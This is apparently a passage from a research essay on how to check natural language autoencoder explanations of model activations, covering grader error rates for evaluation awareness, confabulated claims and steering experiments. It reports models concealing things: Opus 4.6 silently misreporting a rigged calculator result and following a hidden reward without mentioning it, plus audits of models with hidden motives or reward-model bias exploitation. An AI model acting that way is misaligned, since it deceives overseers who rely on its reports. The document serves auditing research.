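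The evaluations are more of a concern because many of them resemble exams, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the hard part of designing the grader was distinguishing references to a test from descriptions of a format. They count "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions) and "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" as aware, but not "Indian chemistry exam format" or "Deliberate pedagogical Nigerian exam answer in progress". The rule is clear enough to apply consistently. But one could reasonably argue that recognising the style of a benchmark question isn't the same as suspecting a test, and two researchers from the same team are likely to share a view on that.

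If specificity fell from 99.9% on coding sessions to 99.5% on exam-like text, the grader would falsely mark about 22% of transcripts, again assuming independent mistakes. That is close to the rates reported for some evaluations. Hand-grading 186 explanations couldn't have detected this drop, because it would add less than one false alarm. False alarms probably cluster in a few transcripts, which would lower the 22%.

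The steering experiment is better evidence on this problem than the drop in measured awareness with more realistic prompts, because it changed the model's activations without changing the prompts. The drop could come from the grader, since rewriting the prompts also removed the exam format. One GPQA question, for instance, became a message from a chemist who had just made a compound in the lab.

The formula can also correct the rates for whole transcripts. With a false-alarm rate of 4% and a sensitivity of 95%, a measured 26% becomes 24%, and 16% becomes 13%. But the interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 14%, which would lower the corrected figures to about 15% and 2.5%. Sensitivity is even less certain. The measure missed cases in the blackmail test that the model had written about, and if it finds only half of all cases, the 26% becomes 48% at a 4% false-alarm rate.

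The same team used another grader to test automated auditing, in which an AI agent investigated the model with a hidden motive and wrote a report. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grader's instructions until it agreed with them, then froze the grader and applied it to every run. Freezing it prevented later changes, but the agreement on those 22 reports is no evidence of accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the grader to produce it. Even if it had graded 22 new reports correctly, its error rate could have been as high as 13%. The researchers also added a rule that gave more credit to evidence from inside the model, because an earlier version of the grader undervalued it. The reason is sensible, but the rule favours agents that have an NLA. A second batch of reports, graded by people who didn't know which tools each agent had used, would show whether it favours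 them too much.

People can remove false alarms from the awareness measure with little extra work. A transcript counts as aware because of one or a few marked explanations, so they can read all of those. To estimate how many cases the grader misses, they would have to take a random sample of unmarked transcripts for each evaluation and read all 50 explanations from each transcript. A sample of 40 transcripts would mean reading 2,000 short texts, and even if none contained a missed case, the true share of unmarked transcripts with one could still be as high as 7%.

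## Checking whether a recurring word is true of the thing explained

Even a perfect grader can establish only that the explanations mention a test, not that the model recognised one, because the explanations could all be wrong in the same way. Counting words assumes that accurate details recur and stray ones don't. This assumption is partly right, but researchers have checked it much less than one might hope.

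### Claims that recur at neighbouring positions

The best evidence in favour of recurrence comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, pick out the claims a reader could check against the text. Haiku then judged whether the text supported each claim and how specific it was. Haiku was generally reliable but miscategorised some claims.

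*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the claims about a theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about a named entity and 24% of those about a detail, such as an alleged quotation. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

To study recurrence, the researchers explained the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. How much more depends on how often true and false claims recur:

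$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{recurs})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{recurs})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{recurs}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{recurs}\mid\text{false})}$$

The table below assumes that true claims recur three times as often as false ones. That ratio is invented, but the first column of numbers is real. The last row is for the normally trained Qwen2.5-7B NLA from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which used a different judge.

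| Claims | True overall | True if they recur |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6, themes | 64% | 84% |
| Opus 4.6, entities | 28% | 54% |
| Opus 4.6, details | 24% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all claims | 7.6% | 20% |

Most recurring claims from a weak verbalizer would still be false. For a format word such as "structure", the ratio is close to 1 because the verbalizer writes it whether or not the text is unusually structured.

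Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction got. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on whether any single claim is true.

### Repeated samples of one activation

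These results compare different positions, while a keyword summary often counts repeated samples from the same position. Neighbouring activations share most of their context but are different vectors, so a false claim recurs across positions only if the verbalizer makes the same mistake on several inputs. Repeated samples all use the same input, so any mistake the verbalizer tends to make on that input will recur.

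The false citation of the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" could easily be a mistake of this kind. That title is an obvious guess for a text about Korean historical records, so it might well appear in many samples.

Training may even reward a repeated falsehood. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small NLAs on stories and marketplace listings built from templates, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed what he calls private codes, which are false wording that the reconstruction depended on. In an invented example, the verbalizer might write "blue" whenever an item is expensive. "Blue" would then recur in every sample for an expensive item and be rare elsewhere, so it would look like an excellent keyword.

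A reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer can expose such a code. When Dingeto switched to one, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. These were toy models, and the evidence for such codes in larger NLAs is weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations and translated them into French, and the reconstruction score fell only slightly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested two released NLAs and found signs of private conventions in the one for Gemma 3 12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

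Recurrence is even less reliable for checking claims about the model's own state, because such a state may last for only one token, while a fact about the text usually stays true for the next ten. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, and the researchers concluded that it was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. An analyst who kept only claims that recurred across positions would have discarded the references to deception.

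An analyst can measure how well recurrence predicts truth for a particular verbalizer. The analyst takes 100 ordinary texts, samples ten explanations of one activation from each, and checks the claims against the texts. The analyst then compares the share of true claims among those that appear in one explanation, in a few, and in nearly all ten. This gives a usable error rate for claims about the text, but not for claims about beliefs or plans.

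### Useful explanations full of false claims

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found very high error rates in all four released NLAs they examined. A language model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text. It had to quote the text whenever it called a claim supported or contradicted. Other judges, who saw only the explanation, answered questions about the source text or picked its true continuation from ten candidates.

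| Released NLA | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions about the source answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 79% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 85% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 86% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 83% | 99% |

An unsupported claim is one that the text neither states nor implies, so the three-quarters of claims counted as unsupported in the first column could include correct guesses. The judge skipped predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation.

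One of their examples shows that an explanation can be useful even when some of its details are wrong. The source says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly says that the text reveals someone's real name, but gives that name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Counting words across many such explanations can filter out false details if they change from sample to sample. Here, a count would probably put "name" near the top and scatter the invented surnames further down.

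Researchers disagree about whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims during training. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, and the Qwen2.5-7B replication also became less accurate. The two studies used different models and judges, so both findings may be right. Neither is a reason to expect that a better reconstruction score will make the keywords more accurate.

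### Matched and mismatched explanations

A judge can often answer a question about a text by guessing from its topic. Lek and colleagues therefore paired similar sources that had different answers to the same question. They illustrate this with "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", where the question is who lent the book. An explanation that mentions only the lending of a book doesn't help the judge answer.

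Let $y$ be the correct answer for one source, $z$ its own explanation and $z'$ the explanation of its twin. The score, which they call hard-negative separation, is

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid z)}{p(y\mid z')}$$

The score comparing a matched explanation with a mismatched one is zero when both are equally helpful. The score has two parts, the benefit of the matched explanation over having none and the harm done by the mismatched one. Without an explanation, the judge gave the right answer a probability of 50%. Late in training, the matched explanation raised this to a typical 68–82%, depending on the model, and the mismatched one lowered it to 8–20%. So these explanations contain information specific to their source, despite their false claims.

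The test is easy to adapt to keyword lists:

1. Find pairs of transcripts with the same subject and format but different answers to one question, such as whether the assistant revealed a password.
2. Make a keyword list for each transcript, with the same reference set and number of explanations.
3. Show a reader one list and the question, without the transcript, and ask for an answer.
4. Repeat this for both lists in every pair, in random order.

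The mismatched condition then requires no extra work, because there are only two answers and the twins disagree, so an answer that is right for one transcript is wrong for the other. If both lists in a pair convey only the shared topic, readers will do no better than chance. With 20 pairs, a reader who guesses has about a 4% chance of getting 26 or more of the 40 answers right. The analyst can test a single word by removing it from the lists and seeing whether new readers do worse.

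Keywords can't answer some questions, however accurate the explanations are. "Alice lent Bob the book" and "Bob lent Alice the book" both have the keywords "Alice", "Bob", "lent" and "book", so the keywords don't show who lent the book. Likewise, "assistant", "user", "password" and "withhold" don't show who withheld the password.

Denamganaï ran a harder test. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account, then edited one or two of its claims to make fluent false versions. A judge had to rank the true account first using different kinds of evidence. A true account can sound more convincing even without evidence, so Denamganaï also gave the judge evidence from the wrong conversation and scaled the scores so that this baseline was 0% and a perfect ranking was 100%. The judge scored 12% with the explanations for Qwen2.5-7B, about 25% with those for Gemma 3 12B, and 92–100%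 with the transcripts.

The explanations were much better for identifying which conversation an account described, so a keyword list may pass the earlier matching test and still fail this one.

### Consistent answers and unfaithful reasons

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) offer a comparison from outside activation research in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. They asked six language models 150 medical exam questions ten times each and had the models name the clinical concepts behind their answers. They then removed each cited concept from the question and asked again, and only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. When a model answered a question more consistently, removing its cited concepts tended to change the answer less often (correlation −0.466).

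Part of that correlation may come from the test itself. If a model gives one answer a very high probability, removing a clue will not change that answer, even if the model used the clue, whereas if several answers are about equally likely, the answer may change even when nothing has been removed. Bolla and colleagues also caution that deleting a concept can make a question less coherent, and that the model may already have the missing information. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a stable answer as proof that the reasons given for it are the real ones.

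### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld illustrate the difference between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. Their example explanation describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state. The second describes what the state does, and reconstruction may not depend on it. If someone replaced the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

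Šekrst and Geld read the deletion results in the same way. False claims helped reconstruction more when they were related to the text, which wouldn't be expected if reconstruction rewarded truth as such. They conclude that the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right activation, and that true claims do best because they are usually closest. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what a state does.

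Besides measuring reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed words in explanations and showed that the changes could alter the model's behaviour. In one experiment, they told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the explanations to describe a penalty for even numbers, turned the edit into a vector and added it to the activation. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, although the edit contained no instruction to write an odd number.

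Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the state to the choice. As with evaluation awareness, they object that it leaves open whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of output. That seems right, but it matters more for some summaries than for others. The experiment gives good support to the summary "the activation carries information about a reward for even numbers", but it is not enough to support "the model believes it will be rewarded".

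### Editing an explanation to steer the model

The method behind the reward experiment works for other claims too. Let $z$ be the original explanation and $z'$ the edited one. The reconstructor turns both into vectors, and the researcher adds their difference to the model's activation $h$ at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$\Delta=AR(z')-AR(z),\qquad h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

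Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rabbit-to-mouse experiment on the carrot couplet succeeded about half the time. In it, they also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and steered only at the line break. Above a certain steering strength, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, but some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is better evidence than any count, but a vector that points towards "mouse" might make the model write about mice even if it had never planned to write about a rabbit. Applying the same vector to a couplet with a different expected rhyme would be a good control. The reward experiment is stronger because its edit didn't name the new output. However, small changes to the prompt affected the result, and it apparently couldn't be reproduced with the public version of the model.

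The team also tried replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited explanation. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, whose NLA was trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The failure in Opus is therefore hard to interpret, because it may reflect the choice of layer.

Šekrst and Geld suggest routinely checking an explanation's claims by editing them. If changing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the analyst marks the claim as unverified. If it does, the analyst steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether it behaves as the claim implies. For a keyword, the analyst can make the same substitution in several explanations, average the difference vectors, and compare the effect of steering with the average to the effects of a random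 vector and of an edit to a format word.

Many keywords may fail at the first step. Dingeto replaced specific claims with false alternatives in explanations from a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, and the replacement clearly affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound because the method is insensitive. In a control, a related test detected only 28% of the topics known to be in the activation. So a claim may be true even if replacing it has no clear effect on the reconstruction.

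### Planted truths

Analysts can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing the summary where they already know the answer. For each of 58 concepts, Bazzani and Mossing built a vector from contrasting passages, added it to Qwen3-8B's activations at an early layer while the model read an unrelated document, and checked whether the explanations mentioned the concept. They dropped "xylophones" because its vector didn't make the model talk about xylophones. Analysts also need to check that each vector works, because omitting a concept from the summary is an error only if the concept was successfully planted.

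The test with invented records used only tasks in which the model reliably made up the information without saying so. A judge looked for explanations that described the information as fabricated. On transcripts without fabrication, the judge wrongly found such a description about 1% of the time. This low rate makes a positive result meaningful, though it doesn't show what fabrication is like for the model.

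To test a keyword summary, an analyst can plant a different fact in each of 20 sets of transcripts, leave another 20 sets unchanged, and have a colleague run the whole procedure without knowing which sets were changed. The words that name the planted facts must not appear in the transcripts. If the summaries identify all 20 facts, the procedure's true success rate on similar cases is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. The unchanged sets show how often the procedure reports something that isn't there.

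The verbalizer must not have learned the planted truth in its own training. This complicates the audit of the Haiku 3.5 model that exploited the biases of reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that auditing agents with an NLA could discover the root cause of this behavior without access to the model's training data. But the NLA started as a copy of the trained model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented paper on reward-model biases. Running the same verbalizer on activations from a model without that training would show how often it mentions these biases anyway.

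### Predicting behaviour

Planted truths tend to be unusually strong and tidy. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would this change your answer?* that a test on ordinary behaviour is harder to pass. They collected surprising behaviours from real conversations and edited the prompts to find what caused them. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30.

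They then asked another language model to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour. It always saw the transcript, and in some conditions it could also use an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE. None of these tools improved its predictions overall. Their outputs changed its answers, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they misled it or left out what mattered.

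The NLA explanations usually mentioned both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. A keyword list removes even those statements of cause. If "parameter" and "range" are both at the top, the reader still has to guess that the parameter names caused the mistake.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what would happen under a different prompt. In their test with misleading hints, performance stopped improving early in NLA training. Denamganaï's results suggest instead that, in at least one case, the activations contained such information but the verbalizer left it out of the explanations. On a similar task with two other models, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could detect whether the hint had caused the answer, but the explanations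 never mentioned the hint.

To test a keyword summary, the analyst compares predictions of how prompt edits will change the model's behaviour, made from the transcript alone, with predictions made from the transcript plus the keyword list. The analyst should write down the edits beforehand and run them only after collecting the predictions. If the list doesn't improve the predictions, the keywords may still be accurate, but there is no evidence that they explain the behaviour.

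### Agreement with another method

A second method can confirm a keyword if that method would probably have given a different answer if the keyword were wrong. In the rigged-calculator case, the explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer later. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. The graph showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call and influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

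Sometimes evidence from outside the model confirms an explanation. Explanations of the unwanted switches to Russian suggested that Opus 4.6 took the user for a native Russian speaker. The team suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer hadn't. This evidence is especially convincing because nobody had used the NLA to produce the training data.

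Agreement with SAE features is weaker evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the features generally supported the explanations, but the features are broad and the claims are often specific. A feature for Korean history would be consistent with both a correct citation and an invented one. Language models also write the labels for SAE features, so the two methods may share some errors.

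Šekrst and Geld point out that independent checks are scarcest where auditors most want them. For example, nobody can look up whether a production model secretly believes it is being tested. They propose reporting the error rate on checkable claims alongside any uncheckable ones, and treating that rate as a minimum. This is a sensible starting point, but they acknowledge that a verbalizer may not be wrong equally often about texts and about beliefs.

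### Training verbalizers to make fewer false claims

Some false keywords may be easier to prevent than to detect. Bazzani and Mossing continued training their NLAs for 50 steps with an extra reward from Claude Opus 4.8, which scored each explanation for accuracy against the text and several possible continuations. This made the explanations' claims about the text substantially more accurate. The explanations became less likely to mention planted concepts, but Bazzani and Mossing found no other meaningful loss in their tests.

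Using the same reward throughout training had a worse result, because the NLA made fewer false claims mostly by saying less. For example, one source text announced a Korean Language Program event at Cornell. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the supervised one described an "academic event or presentation announcement", likely in a "university setting". This is safer but much less informative, and a summary of such explanations would contain many words like "likely" and "element".

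Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Their reconstructor, called Flow-NLA, learns the whole range of activations that could fit an explanation, whereas an ordinary one predicts a single activation. It learns by removing noise from a partly hidden activation, and the verbalizer earns more reward when its explanation helps with that. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% in their own reruns of the standard method to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B, and from 81% to 73% for Apertus 8B. Overall usefulness stayed about the same.

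Most of the checkable claims were therefore still unsupported or wrong after either kind of reconstruction training. Bazzani and Mossing's reward addresses accuracy more directly, but their judge ignored claims about the model's inner state, so those claims didn't affect the reward. Better accuracy on the text doesn't show that they improved. The model that judged claims during training also judged the accuracy test, so part of the gain could come from learning what that judge accepts. Using a different judge or checking a sample by hand could settle that.
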